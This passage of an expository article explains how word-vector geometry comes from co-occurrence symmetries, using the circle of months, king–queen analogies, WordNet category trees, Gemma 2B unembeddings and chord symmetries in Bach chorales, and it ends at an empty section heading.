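The last column is 0 in the edited table and would be 1 without the edit. In every row, the season names form a square in the right order, and only the square's size changes. The strongest pattern gives a positive number to winter words and a negative number to summer words. "Winter" still gets a positive number because its entries with "ski" and "beach" are intact.

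With ten seasonal words per season, the edited table also has two modes with an eigenvalue of −1.83. A factorisation needs these modes to reproduce the zeros, but one limited to two dimensions has none left for them.

*A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) showed that compression lets a word's vector draw on indirect evidence, meaning text that doesn't contain the word. Landauer and Dumais applied latent semantic analysis to samples from 30,473 encyclopaedia articles and tested the vectors on synonym questions from an English exam. The vector for a test word improved when they added samples that contained none of the words in the test. After a correction for guessing, the method answered 53 per cent of the questions correctly with about 300 dimensions, compared with 16 per cent without compression.

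The month experiment used vectors from the formula, not from training, but trained word2vec uses indirect evidence too. Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, trained word2vec on artificial words that never appeared together. When the words shared their context words, the average distance between their vectors was 0.11, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. When the words shared no context words, but their context words had contexts in common, the distance was 0.00. Words with nothing in common were 0.79 apart. The artificial words formed clusters and had no order to recover, so the experiment shows that word2vec can relate words that never appear together, but not that it would put months in a circle.

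### A hidden season

Karkada and colleagues turn the idea of seasonal words into a model with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that changes the frequency of many words at once. Here it is *t*, the time of year that a passage is about. Each word *i* has a time of year *tᵢ* at which it is most common, and its frequency in passages about time *t* is

P(*i* | *t*) = P(*i*) [1 + *g*(*t* − *tᵢ*)].

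The function *g* is highest at zero, falls off equally on both sides and averages zero over the year. If *g* for "ski" were a cosine wave with an amplitude of 0.8, the word would be 1.8 times as common as usual in passages about midwinter and 0.2 times as common as usual in passages about midsummer.

The model also assumes that, once we know the season, the presence of one word tells us nothing more about the presence of another. The probability of finding both words in a passage about time *t* is then P(*i* | *t*) × P(*j* | *t*). To get their overall co-occurrence, we multiply out the two brackets and average over the year:

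P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) P(*j*) × average of [1 + *g*(*t* − *tᵢ*) + *g*(*t* − *tⱼ*) + *g*(*t* − *tᵢ*) *g*(*t* − *tⱼ*)].

The second and third terms average to zero. The average of the last term depends only on how far apart the two peaks are, because moving both peaks by a month just moves the whole product by a month. So

P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) P(*j*) [1 + K(*tᵢ* − *tⱼ*)],

where K is the average of the product. With the cosine wave, K is 0.32 for two words that peak together, 0 for words that peak three months apart and −0.32 for words that peak six months apart. "Ski" and "January" would co-occur 32 per cent more often than by chance, and "ski" and "July" 32 per cent less often.

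This is translation symmetry, which the earlier proofs had to assume. In this model it follows from how season affects word frequency. It covers the whole seasonal vocabulary as well as the months, so the months' circle is part of a much larger circle of words.

### Why a small edit hardly matters

Each eigenvalue of a circulant table is a sum with one term for each word on the ring. If we double the number of seasonal words, each sum has twice as many terms of about the same size, so the eigenvalue roughly doubles. With the cosine wave, the once-a-year eigenvalue is about 0.16N, where N is the number of seasonal words. The gaps between different eigenvalues also grow in proportion to N.

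Removing the direct counts changes 144 entries, each by at most 2, so the largest eigenvalue of the change is at most √(144 × 2²) = 24, however many other words there are.

A theorem that Chandler Davis and William Kahan published in 1970 connects these two facts. It limits how far eigenvectors can turn when a matrix changes. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that covers several eigenvectors at once. We need that here because the sine and cosine have equal eigenvalues, and even a tiny change can mix them. Mixing them only rotates the circle, so what matters is whether the plane they span stays put. For a plane, the theorem gives

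‖sin Θ‖ ≤ 2√2 × ‖Δ‖ / gap.

Θ stands for the two angles between the old plane and the new one, and ‖sin Θ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squared sines. ‖Δ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the change in absolute value. The gap is the distance from the pair's eigenvalues to the nearest other eigenvalue in the original table. The plane can turn only a little if the change is small compared with the gap.

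In the invented table with ten words per season, ‖Δ‖ is 2 and the gap is 22, so the limit is 0.26. The actual value is 0.03.

The months are only a tiny part of a pattern over thousands of words, so even a small overall turn of the plane could destroy their arrangement. But as N grows, the limit on the error shrinks as 1/N, while each month's entry shrinks only as 1/√N. The error therefore becomes negligible even compared with the months' entries.

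*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) had already used this kind of argument to explain why analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" survive the deletion of the word pairs involved. That result comes from *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020).

For the circle of months, the theorem guarantees survival only in the limit where the number of seasonal words keeps growing and the number of dimensions stays fixed. Wikipedia's vocabulary is finite, so the theorem explains why the circle can survive there, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiment.

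### Seasonal words and number words

The experiment does not by itself show that season is the hidden cause, because large tables often contain enough redundancy to restore missing entries. In *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, Udell and Townsend (2017) prove that if the entries of a large table depend smoothly on hidden variables, a few modes can approximate every entry closely. The number of modes required grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, however many hidden variables there are. They warn against concluding from a good approximation that a few meaningful topics produced the data.

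Karkada and colleagues therefore checked which words restore the circle. They made a table of 22 words, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, and again set the entries between months to zero. With a suitable number of dimensions, the months again formed a circle in the right order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months had no clear order. This failure was not due to having too few added words, since there were more number words than seasonal words.

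They also varied the number of helper words and measured how much the restored shape still differed from the original after the best alignment. When the helpers came from the 100 most seasonal words, the error fell roughly as 1/√H, where H is the number of helpers, so four times as many helpers roughly halved it. Averaging independent measurements reduces error at the same rate, which suggests that each seasonal word gives a noisy measurement of where the months lie in the year.

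The way the researchers chose the seasonal words weakens this evidence. They measured how strongly each word's vector was associated with each month's vector, and treated the twelve associations as arrows pointing around a clock face, 30° apart. The arrows add up to a long arrow pointing towards winter for a word like "ski", and cancel out for a word with no season. The researchers picked the words with the longest combined arrows. These words already fitted the calendar circle, so it is not very surprising that the circle could be rebuilt from them.

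Two other results avoid this problem. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, though more slowly and by a smaller amount, so information about the calendar must be spread widely through the language. The original deletion experiment used the whole vocabulary, so it involved no selection.

### Season combined with other attributes

In the model so far, words differ only in season. Real words differ in many other ways, such as being singular or plural, and those differences could distort the circle. Karkada and colleagues therefore combine the seasonal model with the yes/no attributes that Korchinski and colleagues use for analogies.

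In the combined model, every word has a place in the year and a value of +1 or −1 for each attribute. The vocabulary contains every combination, so with one attribute for number it would include "ski", "skis", "beach" and "beaches". Season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, which means that their effects multiply. PMI is a logarithm, so it turns the product into a sum:

PMI = (seasonal term) + (constant) + β₁*a*₁*b*₁ + β₂*a*₂*b*₂ + …

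Here *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the two words' values for the first attribute, and β₁ is that attribute's strength. The two words' PMI is higher when they share the same value and lower when they differ.

Because the terms add, each eigenmode with a nonzero eigenvalue depends on either the season or a single attribute, except one mode that is the same for every word. The seasonal modes are the same waves as before. Each attribute mode separates words with +1 for that attribute from words with −1. The modes are at right angles to one another, so the attributes don't distort the circle.

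The attributes can still change which components the circle appears in. Suppose there are 100 places in the year, season follows the cosine wave from before, and the only attribute is singular versus plural, with β = 0.2. The attribute's eigenvalue is 40, and the two once-a-year waves have eigenvalues of about 33, so the first component of the whole vocabulary separates singular from plural and the circle is in the second and third. But if the twelve months all have the same attributes, subtracting their average vector removes the attribute coordinates, and the circle is in the first two components of the months alone.

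### What the model assumes

The assumption that words are independent once the season is known is false for many pairs. "Ski" and "resort" appear together because they form a phrase. Months also appear together in date ranges such as "from January to March", whatever season the passage is about. If such phrases accounted for most of the co-occurrence between months, other words could not have restored the original entries so closely. Phrases probably affect individual pairs more than the overall pattern.

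The model also gives every seasonal word the same function *g* and spreads the peaks evenly over the year. In real text, "Halloween" should have a narrow peak and "hurricane" a broad one. If there were many more words for winter and summer than for spring and autumn, the sine and cosine would have different eigenvalues, and the circle would be stretched. The perturbation argument only requires the modes that carry the shape to be strong and well separated from the others, so uneven seasons would change the shape without making it fragile.

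The deletion experiments covered only months. Karkada and colleagues say that a similar argument applies to geography, with words for regional features in place of seasonal ones. For years, the corresponding words would be ones such as "telegraph" and "internet". These are less likely to be spread evenly over time, because an encyclopaedia probably has far more vocabulary tied to the twentieth century than to the eighteenth.

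## Word attributes and category trees

Unlike months, years and places, many words have no position on a smooth scale. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, and "bird" and "fish" are branches of the same category. The same method also works for such words if their co-occurrence table has some other regularity whose eigenvectors we can find.

### Words as lists of attributes

Analogies such as king − man + woman = queen work because the vectors for the four words form a parallelogram, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

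Korchinski and colleagues derive this from the same yes/no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, that Karkada and colleagues combined with the seasons. Each independent attribute contributes its own factor to the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate. In the simplest version, half of all words have each attribute, and the factor is 1 + *s* for two words with the same value and 1 − *s* for two with different values, where *s* is the attribute's strength.

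Suppose royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender a strength of 0.2 (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Royalty factor | Gender factor | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king, king | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.92 | 0.65 |
| king, queen | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| king, man | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 | −0.73 |
| king, woman | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | −1.14 |

The PMI is the sum of the logarithms of the two factors. For royalty these are log 1.6 = 0.47 and log 0.4 = −0.92, which we can write as −0.22 plus or minus 0.69. For gender they are −0.02 plus or minus 0.20. If *a*₁ and *b*₁ are two words' values for royalty, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ their values for gender, then

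PMI = −0.24 + 0.69*a*₁*b*₁ + 0.20*a*₂*b*₂.

The constant is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the differences between words. The other two terms are the inner product of two short lists. A word's first coordinate is its royalty value times √0.69, and its second is its gender value times √0.20:

man (−0.83, −0.45), woman (−0.83, 0.45), king (0.83, −0.45), queen (0.83, 0.45).

King − man + woman is therefore (0.83, 0.45), which is exactly the vector for "queen".

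The analogy fails if we use the ratios themselves. Multiplying out the two factors gives

(1 + 0.6*a*₁*b*₁)(1 + 0.2*a*₂*b*₂) = 1 + 0.6*a*₁*b*₁ + 0.2*a*₂*b*₂ + 0.12*a*₁*a*₂*b*₁*b*₂.

The last term adds a coordinate that depends on the product of a word's two values. It is 0.35 for "man" and "queen" and −0.35 for "woman" and "king". In this coordinate, king − man + woman is −1.04, far enough from "queen" that "king" is now the nearest of the four words. M* only approximates the logarithm, so it still contains this term, but the coefficient is 0.014 instead of 0.12, which is small enough that "queen" is the nearest word again.

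With more attributes, the ratios contain a term for every product of two or more of them. The product of two strong attributes can outrank a weak one. For example, strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give a product of 0.3, which is larger than the 0.2 for gender, so vectors with few dimensions would include the product and leave out gender. Taking the logarithm removes all the products, even when an attribute is rare, as royalty is, because each extra term that rarity adds to the PMI depends on only one of the two words.

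In an earlier explanation from 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed that words have positions in a hidden semantic space and that a text is a random walk through it, so words close together in the space co-occur more often. They assumed that the space is spherically symmetric, with words spread equally in every direction. Korchinski and colleagues object that the main eigenvalues of the PMI table would then all be the same size, but the ones measured on Wikipedia vary widely. The strongest eigenvectors also line up with distinctions used in analogies, which is hard to explain if the space has no special directions. In the attribute model, the words are at the corners of a box with one edge direction per attribute, and stronger attributes have longer edges.

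### Analogy tests

Korchinski and colleagues tested the effect of taking logarithms on a standard set of 19,544 analogies, such as "hand is to hands as rat is to rats", using Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words. They calculated one set of vectors from the ratios and another from their logarithms, adding 0.01 to each ratio before taking logarithms to avoid values of minus infinity. Taking logarithms gave better accuracy, which levelled off as they added dimensions.

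The model assumes that every combination of attributes exists as a word, which is false. With 12 attributes there would be 4,096 words. In simulations, the analogies still worked very well after all but 15 per cent of these words were deleted at random and noise was added to the remaining entries. The attribute modes are patterns over the whole vocabulary, so a random sample of words is enough to show them.

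Analogy scores can make a set of word vectors look better than it is. Chiang and colleagues cite Tal Linzen's 2016 finding that simple searches for nearby words do competitively on some of these analogies. The usual test also excludes the three words in the question as answers, so the failed analogy above would count as correct, because "queen" would be the only one of the four words left. Korchinski and colleagues use a stricter definition of accuracy that allows any word in the vocabulary as an answer.

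Chiang and colleagues tested whether the vectors learn a relation from sentences that contain examples of it. For each relation, they removed every sentence containing one of its pairs, such as "Lisbon" with "Portugal", from a 3-billion-word collection of web text, then trained word2vec from scratch. In a stricter version, they removed every sentence containing any two words from the relation's vocabulary, such as "king" with "woman".

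| Relation | All sentences | Pairs removed | Harsher removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and gender | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% |
| Nationality adjectives | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Capitals of well-known countries | 61.7% | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| US cities and states | 14.1% | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| Currencies | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Average | 51.9% | 43.7% | 41.2% |

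Removing sentences also makes the words rarer, so in another version the researchers replaced each removed sentence with two others, each containing one word of the pair. The average was 43.9 per cent, so the words' lower frequency was not the main problem.

In the attribute model, deleting the pairs for one attribute changes only one entry in each row of the table, so most of the accuracy remains. The circle of months survives for the same reason. Korchinski and colleagues deleted the corresponding entries from the Wikipedia table and also found little loss of accuracy.

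Direct examples do matter for capitals, where the drop was larger. Without the sentences linking countries to capitals, the model's best answers to "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to what?" were Barcelona and Valencia, with Madrid fifth. The vectors still contained the step from a country to one of its large cities, but no longer specifically to its capital.

### Co-occurrence on a category tree

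Independent attributes suit distinctions like gender or number, which apply to many kinds of words. But categories are nested. For example, the distinction between birds and fish applies only to animals. Korchinski and colleagues left such cases to future work. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies them.

They used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree of "is a" relations. For example, a bird is an animal, and an animal is an organism. The distance between two words is the number of steps between them on this tree. "Bird" and "animal" are 1 apart, "bird" and "fish" are 2 apart, and "bird" and "flower" are 4 apart because the path between them goes through "organism".

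In Wikipedia counts, the average M* entry falls with this distance, roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235*d*). Each step therefore cuts the entry by about 71 per cent. For a tree of seven organisms, this kernel gives the following table:

| | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| plant | 0.57 | 1.97 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
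| animal | 0.57 | 0.17 | 1.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| flower | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 1.97 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| tree | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| bird | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.97 | 0.17 |
| fish | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.97 |

Swapping "bird" and "fish" leaves the table unchanged, and so does swapping the whole plant branch with the whole animal branch, because every distance stays the same. These swaps play the same role here as moving along the calendar did earlier.

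The premise has weaker support for category trees than for months of the year. Nava and Wyart report averages for each distance with their standard errors, which do not show how much individual pairs at the same distance differ. They also left out words whose multiple meanings would have made their place on the tree ambiguous.

### How the eigenmodes split the tree

The simplest eigenmode assigns 1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to everything else. Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80 in the row for "bird" and −1.80 in the row for "fish". Every other word is equally far from both, so its row gives 0. The vector is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80, and the one that separates "flower" from "tree" has the same eigenvalue.

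Another mode separates plants from animals. It assigns 1 to "plant", 0.87 to "flower" and "tree", and the same numbers with a minus sign to the animals. "Organism" gets 0 because it is equally far from both branches. The row for "plant" gives

(1.97 − 0.17) + 2 × 0.87 × (0.57 − 0.05) = 2.71,

and the other rows are also 2.71 times their own entries. If this pattern used only the words "plant" and "animal", its strength would be 1.80, the same as for bird against fish. The four more specific words raise it to 2.71 because they follow the same division.

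The strongest mode gives every word a positive number. Scaling the four strongest modes as before gives these coordinates:

| | All words (3.47) | Plants or animals (2.71) | Flower or tree (1.80) | Bird or fish (1.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| flower | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0 |
| tree | 0.53 | 0.64 | −0.95 | 0 |
| animal | 0.88 | −0.74 | 0 | 0 |
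| bird | 0.53 | −0.64 | 0 | 0.95 |
| fish | 0.53 | −0.64 | 0 | −0.95 |

The components split the tree from coarse to fine. The three weaker modes, with eigenvalues of 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, mostly separate general words from specific ones. Because the last two splits in the table have equal eigenvalues, any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. A plot of real data might therefore show "flower" and "bird" on one side and "tree" and "fish" on the other, even though that grouping has no meaning.

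Nava and Wyart prove the general result for regular trees, in which all branches at the same level have the same shape. Swapping symmetry alone makes each eigenvector belong either to a single split or to a set of patterns that depend only on depth. It also guarantees that the strongest pattern for a split near the root is at least as strong as the one for any split lower down. If the kernel is also positive and falls with distance, the strongest pattern overall has the same sign everywhere, and the strongest pattern for each split gives all the words in a branch the same sign. WordNet's trees are irregular, so they can follow these rules only approximately.

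### Tests on word vectors and Gemma 2B

For a broader test, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 complete 15-word trees from WordNet for each of 21 root words. They compared the eigenvectors predicted by the kernel with those of two sets of vectors. They computed the first set from the Wikipedia counts, using the formula for word vectors. The second set was the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, the predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. The model multiplies its final state with each token's unembedding vector to score that token as the possible next one.

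They compared groups of eigenvectors because modes of equal strength can mix. Their score for the strongest *k* is 1 if the predicted and measured eigenvectors span the same space, and averages *k*/15 for random directions. Both sets of vectors scored well above a shuffled baseline that assigned vectors to the wrong words. They also beat a stricter baseline that kept the same 15 vectors and shuffled only their places on the tree. Smaller trees of seven words allowed 144 roots, and most of these still beat the stricter baseline.

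The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, where the vectors beat the baselines by far less than the unembedding vectors did. Nava and Wyart used a single capitalised word as the prompt and did not look for the best layer, so a better choice of prompt or layer might improve the match.

### Why concept directions might be orthogonal

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) had already offered a different explanation for this kind of geometry. It starts from what a concept's vector should do. For example, adding the vector for "animal" to a model's final state should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "parrot".

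This requirement has geometric consequences. Adding a vector ℓ to the final state multiplies the odds of each word by e raised to the inner product of ℓ with that word's unembedding vector. The odds of "dog" against "parrot" stay the same only if the animal vector has the same inner product with both. Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with it, and Park and colleagues scale the animal vector so that this number is its own squared length. If the vector for "bird" is an average of bird words, it also has this inner product with the animal vector. Hence

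(bird − animal) · animal = 0,

which means that whatever distinguishes birds from other animals is orthogonal, or at right angles, to the animal vector. Their theorem proves this for all concept vectors that have the required effects.

To test it, they took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They whitened the unembedding vectors, rescaling them so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, and then estimated each category's vector from some of its words. The inner product of this vector with held-out words from the category was close to the expected value, and with random words it was near zero. Shuffling the unembedding vectors destroyed this pattern. The difference between a child category's vector and its parent's was also nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector.

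As *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, that work covers only the unembedding layer and single-token concepts, so it can't place Babe Ruth among baseball players. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports the same near-orthogonality at every layer. The average cosine between child and parent was about 0.72, so the children share much of the parent's direction.

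### What the orthogonality shows

Nava and Wyart applied the same test to vectors they had built from only the fitted kernel and the tree. These vectors involve no final state to steer or next word to predict. The differences between child and parent were again nearly orthogonal to the parent, but they were no longer nearly orthogonal when a random concept replaced the parent.

We can reproduce this with the seven-word table. If a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, the animal vector is the average of "animal", "bird" and "fish". The cosine between bird − animal and animal is then −0.04, so the two are nearly perpendicular. If we replace animal with plant, the wrong parent category for bird, the cosine is −0.56.

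But representations may pass the test even without information about co-occurrence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) argues that whitening and high dimension produce near-orthogonality almost automatically. Random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions have cosines of only about 0.02 in absolute value. The paper reports similar plots for categories filled with unrelated words and for untrained, random unembedding vectors. It also found that words for joy were nearly orthogonal to the vector for sadness, although one would expect them to point in the opposite direction.

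One of their examples uses six made-up tokens, a to f, with vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", d, e and f are "rubes", and a is also a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, blegg is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and lant is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The inner product of blegg with lant is ⅓, and so is its inner product with itself, so lant − blegg is orthogonal to blegg. If rube is used as the parent instead, the cosine between lant − rube and rube is −0.5. These numbers are almost the same as for the organisms, although the six vectors contain no information about any category. The right parent passes and the wrong one fails because only the right parent's average includes the child's words. A random parent is therefore a poor baseline for this test.

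Some of the evidence holds despite this criticism. Park and colleagues' category vectors can be used to identify held-out members, which random vectors would not allow, so Gemma's unembeddings do contain information about categories. Nava and Wyart also estimated each category's vector from a separately chosen 70 per cent of its words. A parent's average then no longer included all the words in the child's, so random vectors no longer gave exact right angles. In this test, assigning Gemma's vectors to the wrong words moved the child–parent differences further from a right angle.

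The co-occurrence result is consistent with Park and colleagues' theorem. The theorem assumes that a model has vectors that change one concept and nothing else, and a model could have learned such vectors from co-occurrence. But the result undermines the inference from orthogonal vectors to a mechanism devoted to hierarchy. Checking for such a mechanism requires adding the vectors to a model's state and measuring which words become more likely.

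The order of the splits is better evidence for the word-count explanation. The co-occurrence kernel predicts that plants and animals separate before birds and fish, which the functional account does not predict. Random orthogonal vectors of equal length have no strongest direction. The eigenvectors of Gemma 2B's unembeddings match the kernel's predictions better than shuffled ones do.

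## Other symmetries: musical chords and the night sky

A calendar shift and a swap on a category tree are both symmetries, meaning they rearrange the words but leave the entries of M* nearly unchanged. Storan and colleagues worked out what almost any kind of symmetry implies for word vectors, and tested the result on musical chords and stars.

### Groups of moves

The twelve shifts of the calendar, from 0 to 11 months, form a group. A group is a collection of moves in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single move in the collection. For example, shifting by 5 months and then by 9 is the same as shifting by 2. The collection must also include a move that changes nothing, here the shift by 0, and a move to undo each move, as a shift by 7 undoes a shift by 5.

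A group acts on a set of words if each move sends every word in the set to a word in the set. For example, the shift by 3 sends January to April and November to February. Exactly one shift takes January to any given month, so we can label each month by its shift from January, with April labeled "shift by 3".

M* is invariant under the group if

M*(*g*·*x*, *g*·*y*) = M*(*x*, *y*)

for every move *g* and every pair of words *x* and *y*. For the months, this is the translation symmetry of a ring. The entry for two words then depends only on the move that takes one to the other.

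### Irreps

We can assign a matrix to each move so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined move. For the months, the matrix for a shift by *m* could be a rotation by 30*m* degrees:

| | |
|---|---|
| cos 30*m*° | −sin 30*m*° |
| sin 30*m*° | cos 30*m*° |

If each month is a 30° rotation, rotating by 60° and then by 90° is the same as rotating by 150°, just as shifting by two months and then by three is the same as shifting by five. Rotations of 60°, 90°, 120° or 150° per month work equally well. So does multiplying by a single number, either 1 for every shift, or 1 for even shifts and −1 for odd ones.

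Combining two of these assignments into one larger matrix, with a block for each, adds nothing new. An irreducible representation, or irrep, is an assignment that cannot be broken into smaller blocks. The rotation by 30° is an irrep because it moves every line in the plane. If we use only real numbers, the calendar shifts have exactly seven irreps: the five rotations and the two assignments of single numbers.

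The entries of the rotation matrices are the same cosines and sines that gave the months their coordinates earlier. Storan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the table for *n* words is invariant under a group with exactly one move for each word, the word vectors consist of entries of the group's irreps:

coordinate of a word = √(λ*d*/*n*) × an entry of the matrix for that word's move.

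Here *d* is the number of rows in the matrix and λ is the eigenvalue. With *d* = 2 and *n* = 12, the factor is √(λ/6), which is the radius of the months' circle.

The proof resembles the one for the ring. Let C(*k*) be the entry for the starting word and the word that move *k* takes it to. By the symmetry, the entry for words *g* and *gk* is also C(*k*). Let ρ(*g*) be the matrix for *g*, and let *u* be a list of *d* numbers. If we multiply the table by the pattern ρ(*g*)*u*, the row for word *g* gives

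Σ C(*k*) ρ(*gk*)*u* = ρ(*g*) [Σ C(*k*) ρ(*k*)] *u*,

because ρ(*gk*) = ρ(*g*)ρ(*k*). The sum in brackets is a small matrix that is the same for every word. If *u* is an eigenvector of this small matrix with eigenvalue λ, the right-hand side is λρ(*g*)*u*, so the table only scales the pattern. We can choose the axes so that *u* lies along one of them, and then ρ(*g*)*u* is a column of the matrix for *g*.

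The counts affect this calculation only through the small matrix. The group therefore determines the possible patterns regardless of the counts, and the text determines how strong each pattern is. For larger irreps, the text also determines the direction of *u*, which matters for chords.

### Flipping yes/no attributes

The attribute model behind "king − man + woman = queen" is another case of the theorem. Flipping royalty swaps "king" with "man" and "queen" with "woman", and flipping gender swaps "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". Together with flipping both and flipping neither, these flips form a group of four. If half of all words have each attribute, the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence depends only on which attributes two words differ in, so the flips leave the table of these ratios unchanged.

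Each of this group's four irreps assigns 1 or −1 to every group element. The corresponding coordinates are a constant, royalty, gender, and the product of royalty and gender. The symmetry therefore allows the product coordinate that broke the analogy in the earlier example. The analogy works only because taking logarithms removes that coordinate, so the symmetry alone does not explain it.

Flipping an attribute is no longer a symmetry when the attribute is rare. If few words are royal, for example, two royal words co-occur far more often than by chance, while two non-royal words co-occur at close to the chance rate.

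### Transposing and inverting chords

In music, the order of the moves can matter. Western music divides the octave into twelve notes a semitone apart and treats notes an octave apart as the same note. The notes therefore fit on a clock face, with C at 0, C sharp at 1 and B at 11. A major triad is a chord made of a root note and the notes 4 and 7 semitones above it, so C major is 0, 4, 7. A minor triad is the root and the notes 3 and 7 semitones above it, so F minor is 5, 8, 0. Each of the twelve notes is the root of one major and one minor triad.

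*Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups* (Crans, Fiore and Satyendra, 2007) describes two kinds of move on these chords. Transposition adds the same number to every note, as singers do when they sing a song in a higher key. Inversion turns each note *x* into *n* − *x*, which reflects the clock face. With *n* = 0, it turns C major into 0, 8, 5, which is F minor. There are 24 moves in all, and for any two triads, exactly one move takes the first to the second. If we transpose C major up a semitone and then invert it with *n* = 0, we get E minor, but if we invert it first, we get F sharp minor.

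Under this symmetry, the pair C major and G major should have the same M* entry as D major and A major, which are both a tone higher. It should also have the same entry as F minor and B flat minor, the inversions of C major and G major.

Storan and colleagues tested this on Bach's 371 chorales, which are short hymn settings. They reduced the scores to 24,374 chords, of which 78 per cent were major or minor triads, and counted how often each pair of chords came within three places of each other. The table for the triads has 300 distinct entries. Under the symmetry, these fall into 19 groups whose entries should be equal, seven for pairs of the same kind (one for each interval from 0 to 6 semitones) and twelve for pairs of a major and a minor chord. Replacing each entry with its group's average gives the *R*² of 0.822 mentioned earlier.

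A high score means more if other plausible symmetries score lower, so the researchers also tried six of those:

| Proposed symmetry | Free values | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| One ring of 24, alternating major and minor | 13 | 0.699 |
| One ring of 12, each major merged with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| PLR group | 19 | 0.442 |
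| Separate rings for major and minor | 15 | 0.440 |
| Transposition and inversion, with similar moves merged | 9 | 0.435 |

The PLR group is the most useful comparison. Each of its three basic moves changes one note of a triad and keeps the other two, taking C major to C minor, E minor or A minor. Crans and colleagues show that these moves generate a group of 24 elements with the same structure as the group of transpositions and inversions. The PLR group also leaves 19 free values, but it scores only about half as high. Since the two groups have the same structure and the same number of free values, the high score for transposition and inversion comes from how those moves pair up the chords.

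The last row is the closest equivalent of the rule for months, where only distance matters. It would give the same entry to C major and A minor, which share two notes, as to C major and E flat minor, which share none. So for chords, the entry has to depend on the whole move, not just the distance.

The evidence for inversion is narrower than the evidence for transposition. Adding inversion removes seven free values because it requires minor chords to co-occur with one another the same way major chords do. *R*² falls by only 0.008, so the chords in Bach nearly meet this requirement.

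### The circle of fifths

The 24 moves have four irreps that are single numbers and five that are two-by-two matrices. In the matrix irreps, transposition by *m* semitones is a rotation by 30*hm* degrees, where *h* runs from 1 to 5, and each inversion is a reflection. The theorem therefore puts the major chords on one ring and the minor chords on another of the same size in the same plane. The counts determine how far one ring is rotated relative to the other.

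The strongest plane in the chorales has *h* = 5, so each semitone turns a chord by 150°. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns a chord by 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours on the ring, which follows the circle of fifths (C, G, D, A and so on).

This ring is strong when chords a fifth apart often appear together. These chords are also five semitones apart in the other direction, so the formula for the ring's strength multiplies their entry by cos 750° = 0.87.

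The predicted positions match those calculated from the counts with an average cosine of 0.98 per chord, compared with 0.40 when the chords' names are shuffled. For the next two planes, the cosines are 0.94 and 0.80. These predictions use averages from the same table as the vectors, so the researchers split the chorales in half and used one half to predict the vectors of the other. With only 12 chorales, predictions from the 19 averages reached a cosine of 0.892, while predictions from the unaveraged table needed about 50 chorales to do as well. If the symmetry were wrong, averaging would have mixed unlike pairs of chords and made the predictions worse.

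Other researchers had already found the circle of fifths without deriving it. *Chord Embeddings* (Lahnala, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2021) trained word2vec on the chords of 88,874 songs from a guitar website and found the circle in a plot of the first two principal components. Some relationships were weaker for rarer chords. *The Circle of Fifths as Latent Geometry in Bach’s Well-Tempered Clavier* (Sadek and Bakarji, 2026) used an autoencoder and found the keys in the same order.

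### Making the data exactly symmetric

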